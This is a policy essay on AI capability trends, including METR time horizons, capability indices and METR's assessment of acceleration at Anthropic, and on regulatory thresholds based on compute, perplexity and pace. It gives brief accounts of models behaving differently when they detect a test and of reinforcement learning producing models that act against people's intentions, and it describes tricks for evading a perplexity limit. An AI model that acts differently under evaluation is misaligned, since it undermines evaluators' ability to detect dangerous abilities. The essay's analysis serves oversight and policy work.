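METR's original tasks all have automatic scoring, so AI companies can use similar tasks for reinforcement learning. Systems may therefore improve faster on such tasks than on other work. METR found similar horizons in mathematics, but horizons 40 to 100 times shorter when systems had to operate a computer by looking at the screen. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found a clear speed-up on several measures around the time reasoning models appeared in 2024, but cautions that the speed-up may not extend to work that is hard to check.

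METR's November 2026 update included tasks that need judgment. In one, AI systems designed new evaluations and METR's researchers graded them. The researchers considered none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarizes a report in MIT Technology Review. In another task, the systems were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. A regulator worried about AI that can choose its own research directions should therefore not infer that ability from the coding trend.

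Companies' records of their own AI use support the same conclusion. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares internal data from OpenAI and Google with time horizons inferred from the same systems' benchmark scores. At 80% success, the inferred horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times as long as Google's. OpenAI's internal horizon also grew much more slowly between June and October 2026 than the extrapolations implied. The size of the gap is uncertain because Naam converted benchmark scores into time horizons instead of using METR's measurements, and some of the companies' internal tasks may have been impossible for anyone. Still, slower growth in real work challenges METR's chart more seriously than shorter horizons alone would, because it affects the slope of the trend.

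Supporters of the chart often reply that other benchmarks show similar growth. A critic quoted by Transformer, an AI news publication, objects that many of those benchmarks also rely on unrealistic tasks and guesses about how long tasks take humans, and that AI companies train their systems to do well on all of them. The similar growth across benchmarks is therefore weaker evidence than it seems.

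### Combining benchmarks into an index

Most benchmarks are useful for only a short time. Ho and colleagues explain that a benchmark can't distinguish between systems that all score 0% or all score 100%, even if some are much more capable than others. Their method, which Epoch AI uses for its Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), links benchmarks through systems tested on more than one of them.

Suppose the chance of success depends only on a system's capability minus the benchmark's difficulty, through a logistic curve like the one METR uses. System A scores 50% on an easy benchmark, so its capability equals that benchmark's difficulty. System B scores 88% on the same benchmark, which puts it 2 units above A, because ln(0.88/0.12) is about 2. B scores 12% on a hard benchmark, so that benchmark's difficulty is 2 units above B's capability. If system C scores 50% on the hard benchmark, C is 4 units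 above A. Neither benchmark alone could have measured that gap well, because A would score about 2% on the hard one and C about 98% on the easy one.

An index of this kind can cover many years and subjects, but its units have no everyday meaning. *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* argues that benchmark scores may show which system is better without showing how much better. For example, scores of 1, 2 and 3 in successive years look like steady progress, but squaring them gives 1, 4 and 9, which rank the systems in the same order and look like acceleration. Anyone who says progress on an index is now twice as fast is assuming that a point near the top represents as much improvement as a point near the bottom.

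### METR's assessment of Anthropic

In November 2026, after an investigation with access to Anthropic's internal data, METR published an overall estimate that the company's AI progress had roughly doubled in pace. EconoTimes' *METR Finds Anthropic Benchmark Progress Accelerated 1.9-Fold Since October 2025* (2026) reports that scores on AECI, Anthropic's internal version of the ECI, had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) reports that METR would not be surprised by any speedup from 1.3 to 3 times, and guessed that AI's contribution to research accounted for "perhaps ≈80%" of the current acceleration.

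Outsiders can check very little of this. Anthropic had the right to remove confidential information, and METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) says the company redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic said it did this to avoid helping other developers. METR could still publish its main conclusions and disclose which ones depended on redacted material. An independent group's conclusion is better evidence than the company's word, but readers have to trust METR's reading of data that, by METR's account, often had several plausible interpretations.

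The published chart also allows other readings. dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, redrew it with a one-time jump when Anthropic introduced Mythos, a new class of model, followed by a slope 1.63 times as steep as before. METR had argued against a jump alone, but a jump combined with a smaller acceleration fits quite well. Noise or hiring could also explain some of the change, and two of the 11 Anthropic researchers quoted by METR mentioned hiring. *Over eight months of progress in two*, an analysis of Mythos, suggested that extra training compute might have caused a temporary leap, or that Anthropic had tuned its systems to its internal benchmarks. METR says it is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration, though it has not made all its reasons public.

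Accounts differ on which period METR compared with the past year. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, says it was March 2024 to October 2025, while Cotra describes it as the previous 12 months.

### Extrapolating an acceleration

*AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) explains why, if AI has doubled the pace of progress, it must have sped up researchers by much more. Suppose capability used to grow by 2 units a year, one from additional training compute and one from better methods. For capability to grow by 4 units a year while training compute grows as before, better methods must supply 3, so progress on methods has to triple. But researchers also need compute for experiments. If their output depends equally on labor and experimental compute, in proportion to √(labor × compute), tripling it with the same compute takes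 nine times the labor.

Cotra first estimates four to nine times, then raises the estimate to about ten because each improvement is harder to find than the last. Anthropic's staff informally reported a twelvefold speed-up from internal models. The match is less impressive given METR's interval. With the even split in the example, a 1.3-fold acceleration would require only about 2.6 times the labor, and a 3-fold acceleration 25 times.

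A more controversial claim is that progress might keep accelerating, because better AI speeds up the research that produces better AI. Cotra says that a naive extrapolation of this kind implies superintelligence within a year. Lifland and colleagues, who run the AI Futures Project, calculate that AI has sped up progress about 1.7-fold, five months earlier than in their *AI 2027* scenario. They now expect AI that can replace a company's entire human research staff in 2027, unless companies or governments deliberately slow down. Before the METR assessment, the most bullish of them had given this a 50% chance of happening before 2029.

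Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, considers the assessment strong evidence that AI will automate AI research sooner than expected, but only moderate evidence that progress will then keep accelerating. The feedback loop is strong enough for that only if effective research effort grows faster than the difficulty of further progress. If a ten-point rise in the index doubles effective research effort but also doubles the effort needed for each further point, progress continues at a constant pace. Davidson accepts that a twofold speed-up rules out the view that a shortage of compute for experiments would prevent any large gain, though the shortage could still become severe later.

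The two possibilities will be hard to tell apart for some time. If Anthropic's progress stays at twice its old pace, the next 12 months will bring as much progress as two years did at the old pace. If the pace climbs steadily and doubles again over those 12 months, they will bring about 2.9 years' worth. Both figures fall within the range of 1.3 to 3 that METR gave for the past year. After a second year, the totals would be 4 and 8.7 years' worth.

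## AI rules that already depend on trends

Lawmakers and AI companies are basing rules on trends in AI without knowing whether progress will keep accelerating. The European Union and three American states have laws that single out the most advanced AI models, mainly by their training compute. In 2026, Anthropic adopted a threshold based on the pace of progress, and OpenAI proposed one based on how well models predict text. Some of the trends behind these rules have already shifted.

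### Thresholds in training compute

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, places extra duties on providers of general-purpose models with *systemic risk*, meaning models whose capabilities match or exceed those of the most advanced models and could cause large-scale harm. As adopted, the Act presumes that a model has such capabilities if its training used more than 10^25 operations. Outside estimates suggest that training GPT-4, the leading model when negotiators settled on that number, took about twice that many.

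California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, sets its training-compute threshold at 10^26 operations, the same figure as in President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, which President Trump later revoked. According to the National Law Review, the law puts the heaviest duties on developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. They must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks, which an analysis for the California Assembly describes as risks of more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage. The law sets no standard for these frameworks and only requires developers to explain what they do.

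New York and Illinois have passed similar laws, which take effect in January 2027. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) compares them with California's. The details below about duties under New York's law come from the trade publication The Paypers, and those about the Illinois audits come from the law firm Morrison Foerster.

| Law | Whom it covers | Main duties |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Developers of models presumed to pose systemic risk, above 10^25 operations | Notify the European Commission, test the model, reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents |
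| California, SB 53 | Developers of models above 10^26 operations, with more duties above $500 million in revenue | Publish a transparency report for each such model; larger developers also publish a risk framework |
| New York, RAISE Act | Developers of models above 10^26 operations with over $500 million in revenue | Publish a safety framework, report critical incidents within 72 hours |
| Illinois, SB 315 | Large frontier developers | Similar to California's, with yearly independent audits from 2028 |

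A compute threshold assumes that the models with the most training compute are also the most capable. This assumption can fail in two ways. If chips get cheaper and spending grows, ordinary models will cross the threshold. The law firm Orrick's *California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) expects this and warns that the law could come to cover many more developers. If training methods improve, as the estimated sixfold yearly gain in efficiency implies, models as capable as those now above the threshold will fall below it.

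Legislators would need to raise the threshold to correct the first problem and lower it to correct the second. If the law is meant for a handful of leading companies, the threshold should follow those companies' models. But if it is meant for any model that could, say, help someone build a weapon, the threshold has to fall as methods improve, and it will eventually cover developers who can't afford much paperwork.

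The European Commission can change the EU threshold without a new law, through a delegated act that takes effect unless the European Parliament or the Council objects. The AI Act lists better algorithms and more efficient hardware as reasons to do so. The threshold also creates only a presumption. A developer can argue that its model is an exception, and the Commission can designate a model below the threshold because of its test results or number of users.

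California's threshold is part of the definition of a frontier model, so the law doesn't cover models below it, however capable they are. *Report Section 22757.14 of the Business and Professions Code* provides for yearly recommendations on the definitions, with the first due by January 1, 2027, but only the legislature can change the definitions.

### The case for counting operations

A developer can calculate training compute before training starts. For example, 30,000 chips that can each perform 10^15 operations a second, running at 40% of that speed for 100 days, perform about 10^26 operations. A model's abilities can't be tested that early, because the model does not exist yet. California's law takes advantage of this by covering anyone who has started training a model and *intends* to use enough compute, as the California Department of Technology's *Transparency in Frontier AI Act* explains.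 The statute also directs the department to prefer definitions that developers can apply early and easily, and that outsiders can verify.

Lennart Heim and Leonie Koessler argued in 2024 that these qualities make compute a good first filter for deciding which models regulators should examine more closely. A compute threshold spares small developers, who can't afford training runs large enough to cross it. It can be wrong about many models and still be useful, as long as crossing it triggers only inexpensive duties. Sara Hooker objected the same year that the relationship between compute and risk is uncertain and changes quickly, so a fixed threshold is likely to miss the risky models.

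Anthropic disclosed that most of its 2026 models, including some that advanced the frontier, used less than 10^26 operations, which supports Hooker's objection. According to *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), Anthropic clarified that this total includes training after the initial stage, such as reinforcement learning. California's law counts that compute too, so on a plain reading it would not have required a transparency report for most of those models.

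Anthropic may still be a frontier developer under the law, since training a single model above the threshold is enough. A reply to backslashN points out that Anthropic said "most", so its largest models, Mythos and Fable, may have used more. The disclosure also does not show that the models fall below the EU's threshold, which is ten times lower. But the transparency report, the part of the law that applies to individual models, now does not cover some of the most advanced ones.

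Kaplan wrote in December 2026 that public estimates of the training compute of Claude models have typically been too high. One estimate had put some of them at 3 × 10^26 operations, and its author was now considering a quarter of that. A developer may find it hard to misstate training compute to an auditor with access to its records, but outsiders evidently can't verify it from the finished product.

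The disclosure could matter even more for a treaty. Some proposals for slowing AI development would have governments monitor every large cluster of chips, assuming that nobody could train a dangerous model without one. backslashN worries that unmonitored clusters may already be large enough. In the less pessimistic reply, a model as capable as Fable would still need 10^26 operations if Fable took 3 × 10^26 and new methods have since made training three times as efficient. These figures are guesses, and another year of similar gains would bring the requirement well below 10^26.

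### Forecasts that developers must make

The EU also asks developers to forecast their own progress. Its code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, is voluntary, but developers can use it to show that they comply with the AI Act. Signatories define tiers for each systemic risk, usually in terms of what a model can do. They then estimate when they will have a model that exceeds the highest tier any of their models has reached.

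The estimate may be a range of dates or a probability distribution, and the developer must explain its assumptions and uncertainties. The code also suggests forecasting trends in algorithmic efficiency, compute, data and energy. These forecasts are meant to help developers have safeguards ready before a model needs them, so predicting a date that is too late is more dangerous than predicting one that is too early.

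A developer must review its framework at least once a year, and sooner if it has reason to think the framework has become inadequate. The duty to review sooner is important because time horizons now grow about tenfold in a year, but it depends on the developer noticing that its forecast has failed.

Developers know more than anyone else about their next models, but they also have a stake in the dates they forecast. A late date lets them postpone expensive safeguards, and an early one may please investors. The EU's AI Office receives the frameworks, so it could compare successive forecasts with what happened, as researchers did with the American utilities' forecasts of electricity demand. If a developer repeatedly moved its forecasts to earlier dates, that would show it was adjusting too slowly.

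### A trigger at twice the old pace

Anthropic's July 2026 safety policy contains a threshold for "dramatically accelerated progress due to AI". Cotra describes two conditions for meeting it. Anthropic must observe or expect progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to AI research. The acceleration must also be plausibly attributable to AI automating that research, rather than to growth in compute or other inputs.

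Applying the first condition requires estimating two rates of progress on a capability index and dividing one by the other. Anthropic fitted a line through the scores of eight of its leading models, up to Claude Opus 4.6, and found a gain of about 13.6 points a year on its internal index. If that is the earlier rate, the trigger is about 27 points a year.

Measurement error makes such a ratio hard to estimate precisely over a short period. On the public version of the index, Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* gives Gemini 3 Pro a score of 154, with an interval from 151.5 to 158.4. That interval spans half a year of progress at the old rate. Suppose each score has a standard error of 2 points and progress has doubled. Comparing two models released six months apart would then give a 95% interval for the speed-up of about 1.2 to 2.8. With models a year apart, the interval would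 narrow to about 1.6 to 2.4, but by then the faster progress would have continued for a year. Both intervals ignore any error in the estimate of the old rate.

The choice of earlier rate may matter more. Epoch AI estimates that the earlier industry-wide speed-up, in April 2024, was 90%. nostalgebraist (2024), in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a running thread that began that year, points out that this acceleration was mainly at OpenAI. The rate of progress of Anthropic's models didn't change in this way until late 2025, when it also roughly doubled. On this view, Anthropic may simply have benefited from large-scale reinforcement learning later than OpenAI did.

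Suppose OpenAI's progress went from 1 unit a year to 2 in 2024, and Anthropic's went from 1.2 to 2.4 in late 2025. Anthropic has doubled its own earlier pace, which meets the first condition, but it is only 1.2 times as fast as OpenAI has been since 2024. The result therefore depends on whether the earlier rate has to be Anthropic's own, and on when AI began to contribute much to research.

nostalgebraist's explanation also bears on the second condition, but it would not have to be refuted before the trigger applied. The acceleration needs only to be *plausibly* attributable to AI. This wording means that an uncertain cause counts in favor of caution, which is sensible if failing to notice AI-driven acceleration is much worse than a false alarm.

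Fixing the earlier rate also helps a rule detect acceleration that builds up over several years. If the rate of progress grew by half every year, comparing each year with the one before would always give a ratio of 1.5, which never reaches a trigger of two. Compared with a fixed starting rate, progress would be 2.25 times as fast after two years, which passes the trigger.

In the autumn of 2026, Anthropic told investors that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. After reading METR's assessment, Cotra concluded that Anthropic had already crossed it. METR's range of 1.3 to 3 is compatible with either view. Anthropic wrote the threshold and decides when it has met it. California requires large developers to follow the frameworks they publish, so a threshold like this could gain legal force if a company included it in its framework.

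More direct evidence about the cause may become available. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes reporting how much of the company's research AI performs, how well people oversee its AI agents, and how it allocates compute. The company also plans to let outside evaluators check these figures. Knowing how much of the research AI performs would help identify the cause, though AI could do most of the work by volume without doing the part that limits progress.

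### Limits on perplexity

OpenAI's November 2026 proposal is based on *perplexity*, which is *e* raised to the power of a model's loss. If a model gives every actual next token a probability of 50%, its perplexity is 2, as though it were choosing between two equally likely tokens. Perplexity rises and falls with loss, so limiting one also limits the other.

Pachocki proposed that developers agree on common limits, based on perplexity and other measurements, and not cross them until they could understand and monitor AI behavior well enough. A week later OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman, supported the idea. *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026) reports that they did not say where the first limit should be, who would check compliance or what would happen to a developer that broke the rules.

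The proposal assumes that a model's abilities depend mostly on pretraining, the stage that perplexity measures. This assumption can fail badly. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, observes that in OpenAI's own data, pretraining scores barely changed in the almost three years between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, except for the larger GPT-4.5. A limit set slightly beyond GPT-4 in 2023 would therefore have stopped GPT-4.5 but allowed the reasoning models that produced most of OpenAI's progress in those years.

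*Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026), a Chinese news report from 凤凰网, summarizes three objections Kaplan raised to using loss as a limit. The first is that loss does not reflect reinforcement learning. The second is that developers could avoid the limit while giving up almost nothing, by making the loss worse without weakening the model. The third is that a limit on pretraining alone would push companies toward more reinforcement learning, which Kaplan thinks is more likely to produce models that act against people's intentions. Anthropic has thousands of reinforcement learning environments, and it reports evidence that flawed ones contributed to some recent incidents.

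*Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) gives an extreme example of how to cheat a perplexity limit. A developer could train a model never to output the letter Z. The model would give zero probability to any text containing a Z, so its perplexity on that text would be infinite. It could still be extremely capable. An auditor would easily notice this trick, but might miss subtler ones or have trouble telling an evasion from an ordinary design choice.

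Comparing companies' models is also difficult because they divide text into tokens differently. Two models that assign the same probability to a passage have the same total loss, say 90, but the loss per token is 0.90 for a model that divides the passage into 100 tokens and about 1.13 for one that divides it into 80. Measuring loss per character removes this difference. Larsen and colleagues think a third party could fairly easily create a shared set of texts for testing every company's models.

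A perplexity limit that doesn't account for reinforcement learning could still slow progress. In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, Ivanov studied reasoning models whose weights anyone can download. Among models with equal perplexity, capability rose 52% as fast as among the best open models overall, with a 95% interval of 35% to 75%. If leading companies' models behave the same way, a perplexity limit would at most halve the pace of progress. But Ivanov warns that they may not, especially if a limit makes later training the only way to improve. The problem of invariance applies here too, because the estimate comes from a period with no limit, when companies had less reason to concentrate on later training.

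Larsen and colleagues support a perplexity limit but prefer other ways of slowing AI progress. They worry that researchers would keep discovering better methods that the limit stopped them from using. A company could then apply all these methods at once if the limit ended or the company broke it, and quickly catch up with the old trend. So they would also restrict progress in pretraining methods.

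Kaplan has published Anthropic's loss curve and offered to work with other companies on shared measures. Besides loss, Kaplan would track a model's overall capability after all its training, its ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI speeds up AI research. Unlike training compute, loss reflects improvements in pretraining methods, but it leaves out reinforcement learning, which compute thresholds count. A rule that used both would still miss better reinforcement learning methods, so a measure of the finished model also seems necessary.

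### How much evidence to demand

The *International AI Safety Report* describes a dilemma for governments. If they act early, they may adopt measures that turn out to be useless or harmful, but if they wait for firm evidence, AI may cause harm first. GovAI's *Trust but Verify* (2026) argues that California's SB 53 eases this dilemma by making companies disclose evidence that can inform later laws, while government bodies check the companies' claims.

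Rishi Bommasani, Fei-Fei Li and other researchers called in *Science* in 2025 for evidence-based AI policy, in which governments base rules on the best available research instead of speculation. They want governments to require more transparency, protect independent researchers who test AI systems, and monitor harms after release, rather than wait passively. A capability trend is one kind of evidence in such a policy, but it would carry more weight alongside observed misuse or accidents.

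In *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025), a reply to the broader movement for such policy, Stephen Casper, David Krueger and Dylan Hadfield-Menell argue that a high standard of evidence favors risks that are easy to study and neglects new or diffuse ones. Tobacco companies delayed regulation for decades by calling for more research, although their own research had found harm. AI companies likewise control much of the evidence about their systems. Casper and colleagues conclude that governments should first adopt rules that produce evidence, such as model registration, documentation and access for outside researchers.

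The two sides therefore agree about much, including most of what SB 53 requires. Reporting duties impose little burden and are fairly easy to reverse, so a modest probability of harm justifies them, and a well-measured trend can be enough evidence of that probability. The two sides disagree more about more burdensome measures, such as a halt to training. A government that imposed a halt too early could lose large benefits, including medical advances, and another country might continue training anyway. It is therefore reasonable to ask for more evidence than a trend before imposing one.

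But demanding evidence of acceleration is fair only if someone outside the companies can get it. Anthropic redacted some evidence from METR's assessment and may have had good reason to keep it from competitors, but a legislator who insisted on public evidence would be waiting for data the company had decided not to publish. Giving a regulator confidential access would meet the demand without helping competitors.

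## Tests for using a scaling trend in AI regulation

A regulator with confidential access to a company's data would still have to decide whether a trend in those data is good enough to act on. Researchers have proposed checks for AI forecasts. *Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem* (Costa, 2026) audits the public record on 62 AI systems and lists what a forecaster should publish along with a date. The list includes a precise target, the version of the benchmark, the tools and computing budget each system had, the missing data, how far the sources depend on one another, and a plan for backtesting. Nguyen and Fithian give five questions for judging whether a time horizon measures what readers think it does. The RAND report *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026) recommends that independent groups stress-test influential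 forecasting models and that policymakers choose in advance the events that would make them reassess.

These proposals mostly concern whether a forecast is sound. A regulator also needs to know whether it is sound enough for a particular rule, and whether the rule will change the numbers. The eight tests suggested below combine the proposals with lessons from chips, climate, epidemics and economics. No regulator uses them as a set.

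1. Link to harm: the measured quantity tracks the harm that the rule should prevent.
2. Causes: the forecaster projects causes and inputs separately instead of relying on the date.
3. Past errors: someone has published hindcast errors for the lead time the decision needs.
4. Rival curves: the forecaster has fitted other plausible curves and reported where they differ.
5. Limits and feedbacks: the forecaster has looked for ceilings that could stop the trend and loops that could speed it up.
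6. Effect of the rule: the regulator has considered how companies will treat the measure once a rule depends on it.
7. Outside checks: people with no stake in the result can check the data.
8. Break and review: the regulator has fixed in advance what would count as a break in the trend, and a date for reviewing it.

A trend that fails a test may still be admissible, but the failure limits which measures it can support.

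### What it takes to pass

Link to harm is probably the hardest test for an AI trend to pass. How long a task takes people predicts AI success well on METR's software tasks but poorly elsewhere. Nguyen and Fithian cite weak relationships between human time and AI success for tasks that involve understanding video and for a broad range of economically relevant work. METR notes that when OpenAI tested AI on programming jobs with known prices, a job's price did not predict success, even though more expensive jobs should take people longer. The METR researcher who reported this did not know why.

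AI systems can also score high on tests without changing what people can do. Sarma and colleagues describe a randomized trial in which AI tools from early 2025 made experienced programmers 19% slower, while the programmers believed the tools had made them 20% faster. AI has improved a great deal since then, so the 19% figure is out of date, but the fact that the programmers misjudged the effect is a reason to measure effects directly. A regulator worried about cyberattacks could check whether systems with longer time horizons also break into more test networks, and whether defenders gain as much from them as attackers do.

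Forecasting from causes requires data on causes and results for the same systems. In Costa's audit, only seven of the 62 systems had both a public estimate of training compute and a METR time horizon. Compute estimates were missing for 19 of the 27 closed systems, including every one released in 2026, and none of the 35 open-weight systems had a METR horizon. Costa's sample is not a census, but outsiders still have very little data for estimating how much of the rise in time horizons came from compute.

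The lead time for the past-errors test is the time needed to adopt a rule plus the time companies need to comply. METR's data begin in 2019, which leaves room for three or four non-overlapping 18-month hindcasts. Researchers studying technology costs had thousands, though many overlapped.

Hindcasts should also allow for changes in the measure. Costa compared seven systems scored on both METR's original and revised tasks, and found that one doubling on the old tasks corresponded to about 1.2 doublings on the new ones. For systems released since 2023, the old tasks gave a doubling time of 165 days. Dividing by 1.2 gives about 137 days, close to the 131 that METR calculated from the new tasks. A rule triggered by a doubling time below 140 days would therefore have taken effect because METR changed its tasks. The ratio is uncertain (95% interval 1.02 to 1.39), and Costa estimates that detecting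 a 10% departure from one-to-one would take about 31 systems tested on both versions.

Companies already adjust their models to do well on measures that affect only their reputations. According to Sarma and colleagues, the version of Llama 4 Maverick that Meta entered in a public ranking was specially tuned and differed substantially from the one it released. A legal threshold would give companies a stronger motive to do this. Models can also behave differently when they are being tested. Bengio and colleagues report that models now more often distinguish tests from real use, so an evaluator could miss a dangerous ability.

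Outsiders need more than published scores to check a trend. OpenAI funded the development of the FrontierMath benchmark and had access to most of its problems and solutions. Sarma and colleagues report that the contributing mathematicians learned this only on the day OpenAI announced its o3 model's score. Few results have been independently repeated, either. Of the 71 quantitative results in Costa's audit, 52 came from METR's time-horizon program, so an error in METR's method could affect most of the evidence.

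As an example of a break-and-review test, suppose a regulator expects time horizons to double every 3.6 months and will treat the trend as broken if the best system falls below half the forecast. If growth returned to a seven-month doubling time, the best system would fall below that threshold after about seven and a half months. A threshold of 80% of the forecast would detect the slowdown in under two and a half months. But METR says its estimates have historically been uncertain by a factor of about two in each direction, so the tighter threshold would cause many false alarms. The regulator also needs a threshold above the forecast, because faster growth could mean the rule comes too late.

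### Three AI trends

The table applies the tests to three trends, which are the fall in loss as developers add training compute, the rise in METR's time horizons by release date, and the rate at which a capability index rises, such as Epoch AI's *Epoch Capabilities Index* or Anthropic's internal version. The verdicts are judgments based on the public evidence in December 2026.

| Test | Loss against compute | Time horizon against date | Pace of a capability index |
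|---|---|---|---|
| Link to harm | Fails: models with equal loss can differ widely in ability | Partly passes: covers mainly software work | Unknown: one score combines many skills |
| Causes | Passes: researchers vary compute and measure the result | Fails: the date is the only input | Unknown: METR thinks AI caused most of the speed-up, but much of its evidence is secret |
| Past errors | Passes for loss, fails for abilities | Fails: the long-run trend was already too low after 8 months | Fails: the faster pace dates only from October 2025 |
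| Rival curves | Passes, but the curves disagree widely about the compute needed | Passes, but the curves disagree about distant dates | Partly passes: outsiders have redrawn the published chart |
| Limits and feedbacks | Partly passes: loss has a floor, but its level is uncertain | Partly passes: the limits of the tasks are known, the feedback from AI research is not | Partly passes: METR looked for bottlenecks |
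| Effect of the rule | Fails for a cap, which companies could evade | Unknown | Unknown |
| Outside checks | Partly passes: good data for open models only | Mostly passes: METR publishes most of its data | Fails for Anthropic's index, partly passes for Epoch AI's |
| Break and review | Not yet set | Not yet set | Not yet set |

Judging a trend by the number of tests it passes would be a mistake. A regulator can fix a missing review date by writing one into the rule, but can't fix a weak link to harm that way. A trend passes the rival-curves test once someone has reported the alternative curves, but it may still be insufficient if those curves disagree about the date or level that matters to the rule.

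Loss against compute is the best-tested relationship of the three, but it is the least informative about what a model can do. Larsen and colleagues report that when Pachocki proposed limits based on loss, the difficulties he listed included the unknown floor on loss and the gap between loss and evaluations that people can act on. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, argues that two other questions deserve at least as much attention as the usual performance measures: how much of model development is done by AI, and whether people are getting better at monitoring it.

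METR's data let outsiders recalculate time horizons, though ErnestScribbler had to ask METR for more data to check whether stronger engineers had set the human times for the harder tasks. METR acknowledges that few of the longest tasks have measured human times, so a consistent error in the estimates could distort the apparent acceleration in 2025. The revised tasks were nearly saturated within a month of release, according to METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026), and Kinniment and colleagues describe the relevant abilities as getting harder to measure even with longer tasks.

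The pace of a capability index bears most directly on the worry that AI will speed up its own development, but it has the shortest record. According to Mowshowitz, METR found no bottleneck or strongly diminishing returns that would prevent further acceleration at Anthropic. This is useful evidence against an imminent slowdown, but a bottleneck may not be visible until a company reaches it. METR published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss, so readers know roughly where the gaps are. Companies' own figures may also depend on policy. Anthropic expects its measurements of AI-led research, oversight and compute use to shift if companies coordinate on the pace of development.

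Sarma and colleagues also rate the signals behind AI forecasts, with trends in compute as highly robust, the continuation of scaling laws as moderately robust, and specific dates for human-level AI as the least robust. These ratings reflect how consistent and independent the signals are, not how accurate they are. A regulator should still hesitate before basing a rule on one projected date.

### Matching the trend to the measure

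| Measure | What the trend needs | Trends that are sufficient now |
|---|---|---|
| Reporting duty | Some connection with capability, and a review date | All three |
| Required evaluation | A link to the ability under test, outside checks, and rival curves that agree over the next few months | Time horizon, for abilities that depend on software work |
| Halt to training or release | All eight tests, plus direct evidence of danger and evidence that the halt would work | None by itself |

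A reporting duty, the least burdensome of the three measures, could require companies to disclose the compute they use at every stage of training, their loss on a shared set of texts, and the share of research that AI performs. These data would help fill the "unknown" cells in the first table. Requiring full outside checks before imposing the duty would be circular, because outsiders can't do those checks without the data the duty would provide.

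If a rule requires evaluations, the trend determines when companies must start testing and which systems to test. The evaluation then measures the dangerous ability itself. If the trend was misleading, a company has paid for an unnecessary test, which is a much smaller loss than an unnecessary halt. The regulator should measure the trend at a success rate that suits the harm. METR notes that some work is worth automating only if AI succeeds at least 98% of the time, so a 50% time horizon can greatly overstate the length of the tasks a company would delegate. An attacker who can retry without being caught may need a success rate far below 50%.

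Halting a release and halting training require different evidence. Once a model exists, evaluators can test it, and a clear failure on a well-designed test is better evidence for withholding it than any trend. Before training, they can't test the model, so the case for a halt depends more on the trend, and none of the three trends is strong enough to justify one. A delay of a few weeks to finish an evaluation needs less evidence than an open-ended halt.

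Larsen and colleagues would not wait for a better trend, because they think control of AI systems, security and society's preparation are already inadequate. They are therefore not very concerned about uncertainty over where to set a limit on loss. If they are right, the main evidence for a slowdown is the state of the safeguards, and the trend shows how quickly the problem could get worse. A regulator would then have to test the claims about safeguards as carefully as it tests the trend.

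The regulator would also need a plan for ending the halt, when companies could apply the methods they discovered during it. Larsen and colleagues think the delay is still worthwhile unless the harm from faster progress later outweighs the time gained. Making that comparison requires a forecast of what companies would do under the halt, which cannot be extrapolated from past growth.

### From 16 hours to a working month

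Suppose the best AI system has a time horizon of 16 hours, an illustrative figure, and a regulator wants a rule in force before horizons reach 167 hours, or one working month. That is a 10.4-fold increase, or 3.4 doublings. At 3.6 months per doubling, it takes about 12 months. At the seven-month rate that METR (2026) found for 2019 to 2025, it takes about 24 months. A rule that takes 18 months to adopt is six months late in the first case and six months early in the second.

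The starting figure may also be wrong. ErnestScribbler found that an error by a factor of 2.3 was possible, so the table shows the months left until horizons reach 167 hours if the true figure is about 7 hours, 16 hours or about 37 hours.

| True horizon at the start | Doubling every 3.6 months | Doubling every 7 months |
|---|---|---|
| 7 hours | 17 | 32 |
| 16 hours | 12 | 24 |
| 37 hours | 8 | 15 |

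At the faster growth rate, an 18-month rule is late whichever starting figure is right. This regulator would therefore gain more from finding out which growth rate is right than from measuring the current horizon more precisely.

Both columns assume that the trend holds for tasks much longer than those that established it, which is uncertain. A month of real work also usually involves other people, while METR's tasks at the start of 2026 were self-contained, so a system with a 167-hour horizon might not be able to replace an employee for a month.

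To finish an 18-month rulemaking process in time, the regulator would have to start when horizons were about 5 hours at the faster rate, or 28 hours at the slower one. A legislature could reduce this disagreement by passing a rule now that takes effect only when a system reaches a specified horizon. If companies then needed three months to prepare their evaluations, the trigger should be about 94 hours at the faster rate and 124 at the slower. The two starting points would then differ by only about a third, instead of more than fivefold.

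A trigger of 94 hours is a little over two working weeks. Sarma and colleagues suggest that governments reconsider forecasts of slow progress after a similar event, when AI completes multiweek software projects on its own. They also warn that yearly assessments will be too infrequent if AI advances very quickly. If the horizon doubles every 3.6 months, a regulator who checks once a year could see a horizon of 50 hours at one review and 500 at the next.

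### Do the tests demand too much?

An 18-month hindcast needs at least 18 months of data from after the period used to fit the trend, and AI developers may change their methods several times in those months. A critic could fairly object that a new trend will always fail tests modeled on decades of solar prices, so the tests favor inaction.

But most of these tests take little time. ErnestScribbler worked alone to reanalyze METR's trend, and AI wrote nearly all the code. A regulator can choose a review date in a single meeting. Even Costa, whose standards are strict, asks forecasters only to show where their extrapolation begins, not to wait for perfect measurement.

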